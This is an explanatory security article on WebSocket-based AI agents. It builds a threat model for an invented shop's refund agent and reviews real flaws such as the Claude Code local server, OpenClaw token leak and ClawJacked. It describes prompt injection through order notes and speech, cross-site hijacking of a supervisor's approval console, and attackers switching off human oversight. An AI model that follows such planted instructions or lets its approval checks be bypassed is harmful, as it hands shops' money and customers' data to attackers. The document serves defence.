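# Securing tool-calling and voice agents that run over WebSockets

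## How an agent session over a WebSocket works

A WebSocket is a network connection that begins as an ordinary web request and then stays open, so both sides can send messages at any time. Web developers first used WebSockets for chat, games and stock tickers. AI agents, programs in which a language model picks actions and other software carries them out, now use them too, because much of what an agent does doesn't fit into a single request and response. For example, a caller may interrupt a voice agent mid-sentence, or a coding agent may need thirty files one after another while its user watches.

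Each message on the connection is an event with a type, such as a piece of audio, a change of settings or a tool call. A tool call is the model's structured request for software to carry out an action with given arguments, such as moving a booking to eight o'clock. The software returns the output to the model as a tool result. The session is the state that the two ends share while the connection is open. Anyone who can add events to a session can steer the agent and, through its tools, reach whatever the agent can reach.

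### The opening handshake

Before WebSockets, a page that needed live updates had to request them repeatedly from the server over HTTP, the web's protocol of requests and replies. In *The WebSocket Protocol*, the internet standard RFC 6455, Fette and Melnikov (2011) list three problems with this approach: several connections for each client, a full HTTP header on every message to the server, and scripts that had to match replies to requests. Their protocol sends messages in both directions over a single connection.

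The client first asks the server to switch to the WebSocket protocol by sending an HTTP GET request with an `Upgrade` header. The `Host` header names the server, and the path identifies one endpoint on it. The `Sec-WebSocket-Key` header holds a random value. A browser also adds an `Origin` header, which identifies the site whose page is opening the connection, and it may add cookies. The client can list the subprotocols it accepts, which are message formats that applications layer on top of WebSocket, and the server chooses at most one.

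A server that accepts the connection replies with status 101, "Switching Protocols". Any other status leaves the two sides in ordinary HTTP, and a server that does not want connections from the stated origin can refuse here with an error code. The 101 reply contains a value that the server computes from the client's key:

accept value = base64(SHA-1(key + fixed string))

SHA-1 is a hash function, and base64 is a way of writing bytes as plain text. The client does the same calculation and abandons the connection if the values differ.

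The key is sent in the request and the fixed string is public, so any WebSocket server can compute the correct value for any client. A correct value proves that the server received this handshake and implements the protocol, but it does not prove who runs the server or who is connecting. The check prevents a hostile page from passing off an ordinary web request or form submission as WebSocket traffic. The client relies on TLS, the encryption layer used by `wss://` addresses, to verify the server's identity, and the application has to verify the client's identity itself by checking a cookie, token or key.

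### Frames, pings and closing

After the 101 reply, the two sides exchange messages, each sent as one or more frames. The standard defines six frame types. Text frames hold Unicode text, binary frames hold bytes whose meaning the application defines, and continuation frames carry the later parts of a long message. The other three types, close, ping and pong, are control frames. An endpoint that receives a ping answers with a pong, which shows that the connection still works but not that the same person is still using it or is still authorized to.

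Either side can end the connection with a close frame. The side that sends it sends no more data and waits for a close frame in return, while the receiver discards any data that arrives afterward. Fette and Melnikov added this exchange because the closing procedure of TCP, the underlying transport, is unreliable when there are proxies between the two sides. The connection can still break abruptly, in which case a tool may have run although its result never reached the model.

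The WebSocket standard defines minimal framing and leaves metadata to the application. The agent's builders must therefore define and enforce which user an event belongs to and whether a tool call needs a person's approval.

### The same-origin policy and its gap

A browser runs code from every site its user visits. The same-origin policy stops one site's code from reading another site's responses. A page on site A can often make the browser send a request to site B, but the browser withholds the response from A's script unless B has allowed A to read it.

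WebSockets fall outside this protection. When a script on site A opens a WebSocket to site B, the browser sends the handshake with A in the Origin header and lets B decide whether to accept the connection. If B replies with 101 without checking that header, A's script can send and read messages until the connection closes. If the handshake also included the user's cookies, B may treat the script as the logged-in user. Cross-site WebSocket hijacking relies on this.

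The Origin header is useful against web pages because the browser sets it and the page's script cannot change it. A program outside a browser can send any value or omit the header. An origin check can therefore distinguish one site's pages from another's, but a server that must identify who is connecting also needs a credential.

### WebSockets and the alternatives

Plain HTTP is the simplest choice when an agent receives a request, works, and returns an answer. Each request carries its own credentials, and each reply belongs to exactly one request. With server-sent events, the server keeps its HTTP reply open and streams text events as the model produces them. This suits a chat window that shows an answer word by word. The stream runs only from server to client, so the user must send any correction in a separate request.

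Long chains of tool calls benefit from a connection that stays open. OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* describes this option for the Responses API, the company's general interface for text models and tools. Each turn, the client sends only the new input and the ID of the previous response, and the server continues from a copy of the conversation in memory. OpenAI says it has seen runs with 20 or more tool calls finish up to roughly 40 per cent faster. That is a vendor's best case, and the gain depends on how much of a run consists of round trips between model and tools. One connection can also hold up to 32 named streams, with up to 16 responses in progress at once. Events from different conversations then arrive interleaved, so the client must sort them by stream.

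For live speech in a browser or phone app, developers have good reason to prefer WebRTC, a set of standards for real-time audio and video. It sends sound over media tracks and events over a separate data channel. OpenAI's *Realtime API with WebRTC* recommends it there for more consistent performance, and OpenAI's *Connect a server to GPT-Live* also recommends it for audio connections between servers when using the company's newer voice model. WebSockets remain common where a server already handles the audio, such as when it relays a phone call.

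A WebSocket delivers messages in order, so settings that the client sends before any audio also arrive before it. WebRTC sends audio and settings over separate channels, so speech could reach the model before its instructions and tools do. The SDK described in OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* therefore waits for the server to confirm the settings before it reports a WebRTC connection as ready, although it stops waiting after a short timeout.

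### One voice turn, event by event

Suppose a caller asks a restaurant's voice agent to move a booking. The turn runs over a WebSocket as follows, using the event names from OpenAI's *Realtime conversations*.

1. **Settings.** The server sends `session.created`. The client answers with `session.update`, which holds the agent's instructions, its list of tools and the audio format, and the server confirms with `session.updated`.
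2. **Audio in.** The client sends the caller's voice in a long series of `input_audio_buffer.append` events.
3. **End of speech.** Software on the server detects that the caller has stopped talking, and the model starts its response.
4. **Transcript.** A separate speech-recognition model writes down what the caller said. Its text can arrive before or after the events of the response.
5. **Tool-call arguments.** The model requests the booking tool. The arguments arrive in fragments, as `response.function_call_arguments.delta` events, and `response.done` then contains them whole, with a `call_id`.
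6. **Tool run.** The client's own code reads the arguments and changes the booking.
7. **Tool result.** The client sends the output back under the same `call_id` and asks for a new response with `response.create`.
8. **Speech out.** The answer arrives as `response.output_audio.delta` events, which the client decodes and plays.

The voice model processes the audio directly, while a separate model produces the transcript in step 4. OpenAI warns that the transcript is only a rough guide and may diverge from the voice model's interpretation. A safety check on the transcript may therefore miss what the voice model understood, and it may run after the voice model has already requested a tool.

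Callers also interrupt, which engineers call barge-in. The server cancels the response in progress, but on a WebSocket the client controls playback. The client has to stop the sound, discard the queued audio and tell the server how many milliseconds the caller heard, so that the server can delete the rest from the conversation. If the client gets that number wrong, the model continues from a record that doesn't match what the caller heard.

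Audio makes up nearly all of the traffic. A common format is uncompressed 16-bit mono sound at 24,000 samples a second. Each sample takes two bytes:

24,000 × 2 = 48,000 bytes a second

To put these bytes into JSON, the text format of the events, the client encodes them in base64, which uses four characters for every three bytes:

48,000 × 4/3 = 64,000 bytes a second

Continuous speech in one direction amounts to about 230 megabytes over the 60 minutes that OpenAI allows a Realtime session, not counting the surrounding JSON. A client that sends audio every 20 milliseconds produces 50 events a second, each with 1,280 characters of audio. A 500-byte tool call takes up as much room as 8 milliseconds of sound, so a limit on total bytes that is high enough for speech puts almost no limit on tool calls. OpenAI accepts up to 15 megabytes of audio in a single event, which is four to five minutes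 of speech in this format.

### The main interfaces in late 2026

OpenAI now offers two voice interfaces. Its Realtime API, with the model gpt-realtime-2.1, works as in the list above. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (10 September 2026) introduced developers to the second, GPT-Live. Its model listens and speaks at the same time and hands reasoning and tool calls to another model in the background. The application still runs its own function tools and, according to OpenAI, is still responsible for permissions and confirmations. OpenAI cautions that a Realtime integration is not automatically compatible with GPT-Live.

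Google's *Live API* gives similar access to the Gemini models but uses its own message format. xAI's *Speech to Speech API*, for the Grok models, uses nearly the same event names as OpenAI's Realtime API. Pydantic, which publishes a Python library for agents, therefore calls xAI's API a clone and reuses its OpenAI code to support it.

| Interface | First settings message | Later changes to settings | Tools | Audio over the WebSocket |
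|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime | `session.update` | Most settings, at any time | Model sends function calls to the client | Base64 in JSON, typically 24 kHz |
| OpenAI GPT-Live | `session.start` | Not the voice model, audio format, voice or delegation mode | Background model requests them | Base64 in JSON, 24 kHz by default |
| Gemini Live | `setup` | None while connected; all but the model on resumption | Server sends `toolCall` to the client | Base64 in JSON, 16 kHz in and 24 kHz out |
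| xAI | `session.update` | Several settings, in mid-session | Functions, plus xAI's search tools | Base64 in JSON or raw binary, 24 kHz by default |

These differences affect what a defender has to watch. A Gemini session keeps the tools it started with until the client reconnects, while a Realtime client can replace the agent's instructions and tools during a call. xAI's binary option avoids the extra third that base64 adds to the size of the audio, but its server accepts both forms in the same session, so a filter that reads only JSON events will miss any audio sent as binary.

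### Properties that matter for security

The client presents its credential once, in the handshake, and the events that follow carry none. A server connecting to xAI or OpenAI's Realtime API puts its key in an HTTP header; in Google's *Get started with Gemini Live API using WebSockets*, the key goes in the URL. Browser scripts cannot set headers on a WebSocket, so xAI has them pass a short-lived token in the subprotocol field. If an administrator withdraws a user's access during a session, the WebSocket protocol does not end the session, so the application has to notice the change and close the connection.

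The server also keeps state, so the effect of an event depends on the events before it. The same spoken "yes" can confirm an address or a payment. Some of this state survives the connection. Google issues handles that let a client resume a session, and OpenAI's *Fork WebSocket* documents how to start a new GPT-Live session from the stored conversation of an old one. A server can also attach a second WebSocket to a running GPT-Live session, in which case OpenAI tells developers to verify that their application has authorized access to the session. A session ID is therefore worth protecting, and having one should not count as permission to use it.

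Either side can send a message unprompted, so an incoming message may not be a reply to the last outgoing one. xAI's server can be set to speak to a user who has been silent for a given time, and to keep doing so until the user speaks. On OpenAI's Responses connection, a client can queue new user input for a response that is still in progress. Software therefore has to match events by identifier, as Google's interface does with tool calls and their results. A client that matches them by order of arrival could attach a person's approval to the wrong tool call.

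Partial content can have effects before it is complete. A program that acts on tool-call arguments while they are still arriving may read an amount of 15 where the finished call contains 1500. Similarly, the user hears the start of a sentence while the model is still producing the rest. A user can also interrupt after a tool has started. Google may respond to an interruption with a notice that earlier tool calls should not have run, and it suggests that clients try to undo any side effects. That can work for a calendar entry, but not for a sent email.

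## Drawing up the threat model

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, who could attack it, which parts each attacker can reach, and what should stop them. It works best when it covers a single system, because the same event can be harmless in one agent and cost money in another. From here on, we use the example of an invented shop whose support agent can issue refunds.

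### The shop's support agent

Customers reach the agent by browser or phone. It looks up orders, tracks parcels and issues refunds of up to $500. Refunds of $50 or less go through automatically, and a supervisor has to approve larger ones in a web console. The payment service returns the money only to the card that paid for the order.

The shop runs a gateway, the server that holds the agent's sessions, settings and credentials and passes commands to its tools. Everything else connects to it:

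- The customer's browser opens a WebSocket to the gateway once the customer has logged in on the shop's website.
- A phone company relays the sound of each call over another WebSocket. Phone callers have no login.
- The gateway opens a WebSocket to a model provider, whose voice model produces speech and tool calls.
- The gateway runs the tools. The order database and the payment account belong to the shop. The parcel tracker belongs to a delivery firm, and the gateway reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools on separate servers.
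- The supervisor's console is a web page with its own WebSocket to the gateway. A helper program on the supervisor's computer stores the console's login token and passes it to the page through localhost, the address by which programs on one machine reach each other.

### What the shop has to protect

Credentials come first because a thief who has the shop's payment key does not need the agent. The shop also holds its customers' login cookies, the supervisor's token and an API key for the model provider. According to *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems published by the American non-profit MITRE, developers often leave such keys in an agent's configuration files for convenience, although there are safer places to store them.

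Customer data includes names, addresses, order histories and call recordings. The gateway can read every customer's records, so one faulty check can expose all of them. The agent can pay out money only as refunds of at most $500 each, but nothing so far limits the number of refunds.

The approval record shows who approved which refund, for what amount and when. The shop needs it to trace bad refunds, and an attacker who could edit it could hide a theft. The approval step needs protection too. MITRE describes attackers who switch off human oversight in an agent's configuration, and others who flood reviewers with trivial actions to review.

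Finally, every minute of conversation costs the shop money. MITRE calls it cost harvesting when an attacker runs up a victim's bill through many simple requests, a few very heavy ones, or instructions that send an agent into loops of tool calls. *Security*, a guide from the voice-agent software company SignalWire, adds toll fraud, in which unauthorized phone calls generate charges.

### Parties and trust boundaries

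Each party has limited permissions. Customers may read their own orders and request refunds on them. The supervisor may approve or reject a refund but not change its amount. The delivery firm may report where a parcel is, and the model provider may process conversations and propose tool calls. A trust boundary lies wherever data from one party reaches software that can do more than that party is allowed to.

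The gateway is the model provider's client, so it can replace the agent's instructions and tools during a session. A customer should never be able to do this. The gateway therefore has to reject any event from the customer's browser that would change the agent's settings.

The connection from the model provider also needs a boundary, even though the shop pays for the service and wrote the agent's instructions. A tool call may result from those instructions, something the customer said or text in a parcel record. The gateway cannot reliably determine which, so it should check each tool call as strictly as a request straight from the customer.

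Localhost needs one as well. The supervisor's computer runs many programs besides the helper, and any of them can try to connect to it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's words and the tool results as one body of input. Training makes it more likely to follow the shop's instructions than instructions in an order note, but no software rule enforces that preference. Prompt injection is text or sound from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction.

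MITRE divides prompt injection by how it arrives. In a direct injection, a caller might falsely claim to be the store manager and demand a refund. An indirect injection reaches the agent through data it reads later, such as instructions a customer writes in an order's gift message. An injection can also stay in a record until an event, such as a return request, makes the agent open it. MITRE adds that the effects can persist through an interactive session. A voice session can last an hour, so a sentence from the first minute may still affect a refund near the end.

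A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. Suppose the gateway's database account can read any order and the lookup tool accepts whatever order number the model supplies. A customer can then ask about another customer's order, and the database will return it because the request comes from the gateway. A browser can also be a confused deputy. In cross-site WebSocket hijacking, another site's page opens a connection to the gateway, and the browser sends the customer's cookies with it.

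Prompt injection concerns what the model does with its input, while the confused deputy problem concerns whose rights the software uses when it acts. The shop can reduce prompt injection with better models and filters, but it can't count on removing it. It can remove the confused deputy problem for order lookups by having the gateway take the customer's identity from the login and the database return only that customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplies. SignalWire recommends the same design when it contrasts a tool that runs any database query with one that returns only the authenticated caller's balance.

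Refunds are harder to secure. A customer is entitled to request a refund on their own order, but whether they deserve one may depend on a claim that an identity check can't verify, such as that a lamp was broken. The shop can only limit how much someone can gain from a false claim and send the expensive cases to a person.

### Attackers by position

What an attacker can do depends mostly on which part of the stream they can read or write. The attackers below differ in this access, and one person may have several kinds at once.

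**A website open in the user's browser.** A hostile page can't listen to a WebSocket that the shop's page has already opened, but it can try cross-site WebSocket hijacking, which exploits a flaw in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. If that works, the page can read from and write to a session in the user's name. According to PortSwigger's *Cross-site WebSocket hijacking*, a handshake that relies only on cookies, with no token or other unpredictable value, is probably vulnerable. The attack could target a customer's chat or the supervisor's console, and the attacker would gain far more from the console.

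**An authenticated user may be malicious.** Customers control their own browsers, so they can bypass any check that runs only in the page by rewriting its script or connecting with their own program. They can send any event that the gateway accepts from a browser and read everything it returns, including events that the page never displays. If the gateway forwards the provider's events unfiltered, these may include the agent's instructions and full tool results.

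**Someone within earshot or on the line.** A person in the room, a television or a third party on a phone call can send the agent only sound and hear only its replies, but that sound can still influence tool calls. SignalWire warns about recordings and background noise, and notes that callers can fake their caller ID. The shop should treat a phone caller as unverified until they pass a further check, such as entering a code that the shop sends to the contact details on file.

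**An attacker can write content that the agent reads.** Anyone who places an order can write a gift message or a reason for a return. The attacker usually sees no reply and can't choose exactly when the agent will read the text, but the agent may read it in a session belonging to someone with more rights than the attacker. The supervisor's console is the obvious target, because the agent summarizes each case there and a planted sentence could distort the summary.

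**A malicious tool or model server.** The delivery firm's server reads the arguments of each tracking request and writes results that go straight into the model's input. It also supplies the tool description that the model uses. A hostile model server could read every conversation and write any tool call, so the gateway and the payment service must enforce the refund limits outside the model.

Another program on the supervisor's computer can connect to the helper and claim any origin. It may also be able to read the token from disk, since the operating system may let a program running under the supervisor's account open the same files as the helper.

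**A network observer**, meaning someone on the same network, can read and alter every event if the connection doesn't use TLS. TLS prevents this, but the observer can still see addresses, timing and message sizes.

| Attacker | Reach | Worst outcome for the shop | Control that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website in the browser | Reads and writes a session under the user's login | Approves refunds as the supervisor | Gateway checks the origin and requires a token the site cannot obtain |
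| Malicious customer | Writes any event the gateway accepts; reads all it returns | Repeated undeserved refunds; high compute bills | Tools check who owns the order and enforce totals; gateway limits usage |
| Someone within earshot or on the line | Writes sound; hears replies | Learns a customer's address; triggers unwanted refunds | Further identity check before the agent discloses data or acts |
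| Author of content | Writes text in records; usually reads nothing | Misleads the supervisor into approving a refund | Console shows the original records beside the request |
| Tool or model server | Tool server: its own arguments and results. Model server: everything | Copies customer data; makes false tool calls | Gateway sends each server the minimum and enforces limits itself |
| Another program on the machine | Connects to the helper; may read local files | Steals the token and approves refunds | Helper requires a secret; each approval needs a second device |
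| Network observer | Everything without TLS; timing and sizes with it | Steals a login token | TLS on every connection that leaves a machine |

No control in the table covers every threat. An origin check, for example, does nothing against a local program, and a second device cannot help a supervisor who has read a misleading summary.

### The three threats to address first

The shop has no incident figures from which to calculate probabilities, and published catalogues don't supply them. MITRE labels each ATLAS technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, but the labels don't reliably show how often a technique is used. MITRE marks phishing with cloned voices and faces as feasible, even though the same entry lists a case in which an engineering firm reportedly lost $25 million. The ranking here is therefore a judgement based on how easily an attacker can reach the position, what they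 gain, and how far the shop can rely on its controls.

**1. A customer who talks the agent into undeserved refunds.** Anyone can open an account, and the money goes to the attacker's own card. The agent also has to judge claims that it often can't verify. The $50 threshold offers less protection than it seems to, because a customer can split a claim:

10 refunds × $50 = $500, with no approval

The rule should count earlier refunds on the same order:

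approval needed if (earlier refunds + new refund) > $50

A customer with 20 orders could still collect $1,000 in automatic refunds, so the shop also needs a limit on each customer's total. A daily limit for the whole shop covers attackers with many accounts. If that limit is $2,000, the shop loses at most $2,000 a day in automatic refunds, even if the model's judgement fails completely.

**2. A hostile website can take over the supervisor's console.** This attack works only if a supervisor visits the site while logged in, so it is less likely than an attack by a dishonest customer. But one success removes the approval step for every refund the attacker can request. The shop should fix this first, because an origin check and a token in the handshake take little work and stop the attack reliably.

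**3. Instructions hidden in content.** An attacker can plant these for the price of a cheap order, and no filter will catch them all. They rank below the console attack because the shop's other rules limit the damage. Lookups return only the current customer's orders, and refunds go only to the original card. The main remaining risk is that hidden instructions mislead the supervisor, so the console should show source records.

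The other four threats rank lower for reasons specific to this shop. Sound in the room cannot cause money to be sent to a stranger, because the payment service does not allow it. An attack through a local program requires an infected computer, an attack through a hostile server requires a compromised supplier, and TLS prevents most of what a network observer could do. A small change to the agent's abilities could reorder the list. If the agent could issue gift-card codes and read them aloud, a voice in the background could be used to steal them. If it could run commands on the gateway, hidden instructions would move to the top of the list.

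MITRE (2026) applied a related method to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight. The researchers mapped attacks to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. The shop's refund function is a similar chokepoint. Attackers must use it to move money unless they steal the payment key, so a limit on it works against every position in the table.

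### What published guidance covers

A team can check its table against several published lists, each written for a different kind of system.

WebSocket guides explain how to secure the connection. *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* (Schneider, 2013) describes that attack. For hardening advice, it now refers readers to the WebSocket Security Cheat Sheet from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. Y-Security's *Testing WebSockets* (2024), a copy of a chapter from OWASP's testing guide, covers origin checks, authorization and unsafe input. The checklist in *WebSocket Security* adds TLS, authentication, timeouts, and limits on message size and rate. These measures apply to the shop unchanged, but a valid message can still contain a sentence that manipulates the model.

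OWASP has a separate list for agents, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026, and says that more than 100 experts contributed to it. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced the list's ten categories, from goal hijacking to rogue agents, and named a real incident for six of them. They named none for human-agent trust exploitation, which Microsoft describes as abusing people's trust to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. That category is still one of the most useful for the shop because it directly concerns the supervisor.

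ATLAS gives the most detail on attack methods. According to its entry on tool invocation, agents may have access to tools that their users cannot reach directly, which is the condition for a confused deputy. Its entries fit audio attacks less closely. One covers attackers who influence a model through the physical place where it collects data, and the entry on cloned voices covers calls that deceive people rather than agents.

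STRIDE is a general checklist from Microsoft that covers spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team goes through all six at each trust boundary. Considering repudiation, where someone can deny having acted, shows the need for the approval record. Indirect prompt injection fits the categories less well. The gift message comes from the customer and nobody has altered it, so a reviewer will find neither spoofing nor tampering. The problem appears only when the model acts on the text with the gateway's rights.

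| Attacker | WebSocket guides | OWASP agentic list | MITRE ATLAS | STRIDE | SignalWire threat table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website in the browser | Origin check | Empty | Broad entry on public-facing applications | Spoofing | Empty |
| Malicious customer | Authorization, rate limits | Goal hijack, tool misuse | Direct injection, tool invocation | Elevation of privilege | Social engineering, prompt injection |
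| Someone within earshot or on the line | Empty | Empty | Physical environment access | Spoofing | Empty; covered elsewhere in the guide |
| Author of content | Empty | Goal hijack, memory poisoning | Indirect injection | Poor fit | Empty |
| Tool or model server | Empty | Supply chain | Tool poisoning | Spoofing, tampering | Empty |
| Another program on the machine | Authentication | Partly, under identity abuse | Credentials in agent configuration | Spoofing, information disclosure | Unauthorized access |
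| Network observer | TLS | Messages between agents only | Better covered by ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue | Information disclosure, tampering | Man-in-the-middle |

"Empty" means no heading or listed measure specifically addresses the position. The column for the WebSocket guides is based on the testing chapter and the checklist, not the cheat sheet.

SignalWire's table of eight threats treats the caller as the main source of manipulation, so it omits manipulation by whoever wrote a record that the agent reads. Against social engineering, SignalWire recommends clear boundaries in the prompt and restrictions on functions. The restrictions are the stronger defence because they hold whatever the model does, while the prompt depends on the same model that the caller is trying to manipulate. SignalWire also advises that agents ask callers to confirm financial transactions aloud, which protects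 an honest caller from a misunderstanding but doesn't stop a dishonest one. Its sample rate limiter counts requests by caller ID, which callers can fake according to the same guide, so an attacker would get a new allowance with each change of number.

None of the headings in OWASP's agentic list or SignalWire's table covers the order and timing of events on an open connection. The shop can fill that gap by using its provider's documentation to record, for each event type, who may send it and what happens if it arrives late, twice or from the wrong party. For instance, a duplicate refund approval should not trigger a second payment.

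## Controlling who can open a connection

A server can refuse a client at the handshake, before any event reaches the agent. To decide, it needs to check which website, if any, is opening the connection and whether the client has a valid credential. Several agent products in 2025 and 2026 skipped one or both checks, so websites could reach agents running on their visitors' computers.

### The two forms of cross-site WebSocket hijacking

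The classic form of cross-site WebSocket hijacking depends on cookies. If a supervisor who is logged in to the shop's refund console opens a hostile page, that page can start a WebSocket handshake with the gateway, and the browser attaches the supervisor's cookie. A gateway that doesn't check the Origin header then gives the page a session with the supervisor's rights.

The local form of the attack needs no cookie. Many developer tools run a small WebSocket server on the user's computer that listens only on localhost. The developers may not require a credential if they assume that anything connecting from the same computer belongs to the user. But the browser also runs on that computer, so a script from any site the user visits could try to connect.

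A cookie's SameSite setting controls whether the browser attaches the cookie to requests that another site's page starts. With `Strict`, the browser never attaches it, and with `Lax`, it does so only when the user navigates to the cookie's site, for example by following a link. A WebSocket handshake isn't a navigation, so either setting keeps the cookie out of a handshake started by a hostile page on another site, and the gateway treats the connection as not logged in. Chrome treats a cookie without the setting as `Lax`, but not every browser does, so the server should set it explicitly.

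SameSite leaves some gaps even against the classic form of the attack. Browsers count all subdomains of a registered domain as one site, so a compromised page on the shop's review subdomain could still open a connection with the supervisor's cookie attached. A chat widget that other companies embed in their pages may need `SameSite=None`, which turns the protection off. SameSite does nothing against the local form, because a server that requires no credential doesn't check cookies.

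An origin check works against both forms. The server compares the Origin header with a list of exact addresses, including protocol and port, and refuses the handshake if it finds no match. Partial matches are dangerous. *Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis by van Ieperen (2026), describes ASUS driver software that accepted any origin containing the company's domain name, so an attacker could pass the check with a longer domain that included that name. The list should also exclude `null`, which browsers send as the origin of some pages, such as those in sandboxed frames.

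### Claude Code's unauthenticated local server

Claude Code is Anthropic's terminal-based coding agent. Its code editor extensions start a local MCP server that gives the agent information such as which files the user has open. According to Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025), this server accepted WebSocket connections without authenticating the client, so any website the user visited could connect and call the server's tools.

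OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, shows that the damage depended on which editor the extension ran in. In Visual Studio Code and editors derived from it, an attacker could read any file, but could run code only if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. In JetBrains editors, an attacker could get the user's text selections and lists of open files and syntax errors.

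The flaw affected versions 0.2.116 to 1.0.23 of the Visual Studio Code extension and 0.1.1 to 0.1.8 of the JetBrains one. Anthropic released the patch on 13 June 2025, ten days before the advisory. The extensions update automatically, but users have to restart the editor for the new version to take effect.

The server listened only on localhost and its port number varied, but neither protected it. The hostile script runs in a browser on the same computer, so it can reach localhost, and it can search all 65,536 port numbers.

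Anthropic fixed this by adding a token, which the extension now stores in a lock file on the user's disk and the Claude Code program presents when it connects. Datadog found this by comparing the published packages before and after the patch. A web page can't read files on the disk, so it can't obtain the token. Other programs running under the same user account can often read the lock file, so this fix does little against malware already on the computer.

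### OpenClaw's leaked token

OpenClaw's gateway required a credential, either a long random token or a password, so a hostile page had to obtain one. The flaw CVE-2026-25253 exposed the token.

Users manage OpenClaw through a control page in their browser. As OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) explains, this page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, connected to that address as soon as it loaded, and sent the stored token. An attacker could therefore steal the token by getting a user to click a link that named the attacker's server.

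An origin check on the user's gateway could not have prevented this leak, because OpenClaw's own page opened the connection to the attacker's server. Listening only on localhost didn't help either, since the browser's connection was outgoing.

To use the stolen token, the attacker still had to reach the gateway, and most OpenClaw gateways are not accessible from the internet. The security company that reported the flaw, depthfirst, also found in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) that the gateway ignored the Origin header, so a hostile page could connect to it from inside the user's browser and present the token. The token let the attacker change the approval settings and run commands on the computer.

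OpenClaw fixed the leak in version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January according to The Hacker News (2026). The control page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. depthfirst lists versions up to 2026.1.24-1 as affected, while NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, lists everything before 2026.1.29. The wider range is safer for administrators to use.

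### What the January fix left open

The confirmation step prevents a silent leak, but a user may still approve an address they don't recognize. It also doesn't cancel tokens that have already leaked, and depthfirst advised users to replace any that might have been exposed. Neither depthfirst nor OSV mentions an origin check among the changes. If the release didn't include one, a page with a valid token could still reach the gateway through the user's browser.

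OpenClaw closed several related holes over the following weeks:

- **Version 2026.2.1:** OSV's *CVE-2026-28458* concerns a local WebSocket used by an optional browser extension. It required no token, so a website could connect and steal login cookies.
- **Version 2026.2.2:** The gateway skipped its check of a device's identity if the client sent a token, without first checking that the token was valid. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10.
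- **Version 2026.2.14:** Until this release, someone able to call certain tools could still point OpenClaw at a gateway address of their choice, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026). Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317* describes another flaw fixed in the same version: the local HTTP routes that control OpenClaw's browser accepted requests from other sites.

These were separate defects, and the January patch was not meant to fix them all. But they show how easily a check on one endpoint can be missing from another. A safer design has a single admission routine that every local endpoint, HTTP or WebSocket, must call before it does anything else. That routine must validate the credential, since an attacker can send a made-up one.

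### ClawJacked and guessable passwords

Four weeks after the January release, Luz (2026), in *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, described a takeover that required no stolen token. Luz's company, Oasis Security, named it ClawJacked. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) identifies three faults that an attacker could combine:

- The gateway by now checked the Origin header for some clients, including its control page, but not for others.
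- It did not limit failed password attempts from localhost.
- It could pair a new device from localhost automatically, without asking the user.

A hostile page could use the user's browser to guess the OpenClaw gateway's password, log in and register as a trusted device. OpenClaw released the fix in version 2026.2.25 on 26 February (The Hacker News, 2026). The gateway now also checks the origin of other direct browser connections and limits their failed login attempts, even on localhost. It no longer silently pairs browser clients other than the control page.

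The first of these faults is easy to repeat. A client's description of itself is no more reliable than any other unauthenticated data, so a server shouldn't use it to decide whether to check the origin. If the handshake contains an Origin header, the server should check it, whatever the client claims to be.

Luz called the attack trivial and said that any website could carry it out, but according to OSV, it works only if the gateway uses a password and the attacker can guess it. GitHub rates the flaw moderate, while one version of the standard scoring system gives it 7.5 out of 10 and a newer version gives it 5.7. The conditions for the attack are more useful to an administrator than these ratings, because a gateway that used a long random token was not exposed to guessing.

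CVE-2026-25253 covers only the leaked token. ClawJacked has a separate number, listed in GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026). An installation still on 2026.1.29 has the fix for the leak but remains open to password guessing.

Luz measured hundreds of guesses a second from a script in a browser. As an illustration, take 300 guesses a second and a list of 10,000 common passwords:

10,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 33 seconds

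With a limit of five attempts a minute, the same list takes much longer:

10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 minutes ≈ 33 hours

The user would have to keep the hostile page open for more than a day. The limit does less for someone who chose one of the 100 most common passwords, because the script could try all of those in 20 minutes. A random 128-bit token has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so even without any limit guessing is hopeless:

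2¹²⁸ ÷ 300 ≈ 1.1 × 10³⁶ seconds

That is about 3.6 × 10²⁸ years. A local agent should therefore generate its own token during installation instead of asking the user to think of a password.

If a server applies one rate limit to all localhost connections, a hostile web page can use up the allowed attempts and lock out the user's own tools. Setting separate limits for browser connections and other programs avoids this.

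### DNS rebinding and the Host header

DNS translates domain names into network addresses. In a DNS rebinding attack, the attacker's domain first points to the attacker's web server, which delivers a hostile page. The attacker then changes the domain's address to one on the user's computer or network. Van Ieperen explains that the same-origin policy doesn't help because the name, protocol and port are unchanged, so the browser treats the page and the local server as the same origin.

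The local server can still detect the attack, because the handshake contains the attacker's domain in both the Origin and Host headers. Checking the origin against a fixed list will block it. But some WebSocket libraries only compare the two headers with each other by default, and in this attack they match. A Host check blocks the attack by accepting only the server's own names, such as `localhost` and `127.0.0.1`.

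A local server that also answers ordinary HTTP requests has another reason to check the Host header. Browsers usually omit the Origin header from simple requests to the same origin. After rebinding, the browser treats the local server as the same origin, so the server may have no Origin header to check.

Public services that use TLS are less exposed to DNS rebinding. The browser expects a certificate for the attacker's domain, which the real service can't supply, so the connection fails. Local servers often run without TLS, so they don't get this protection.

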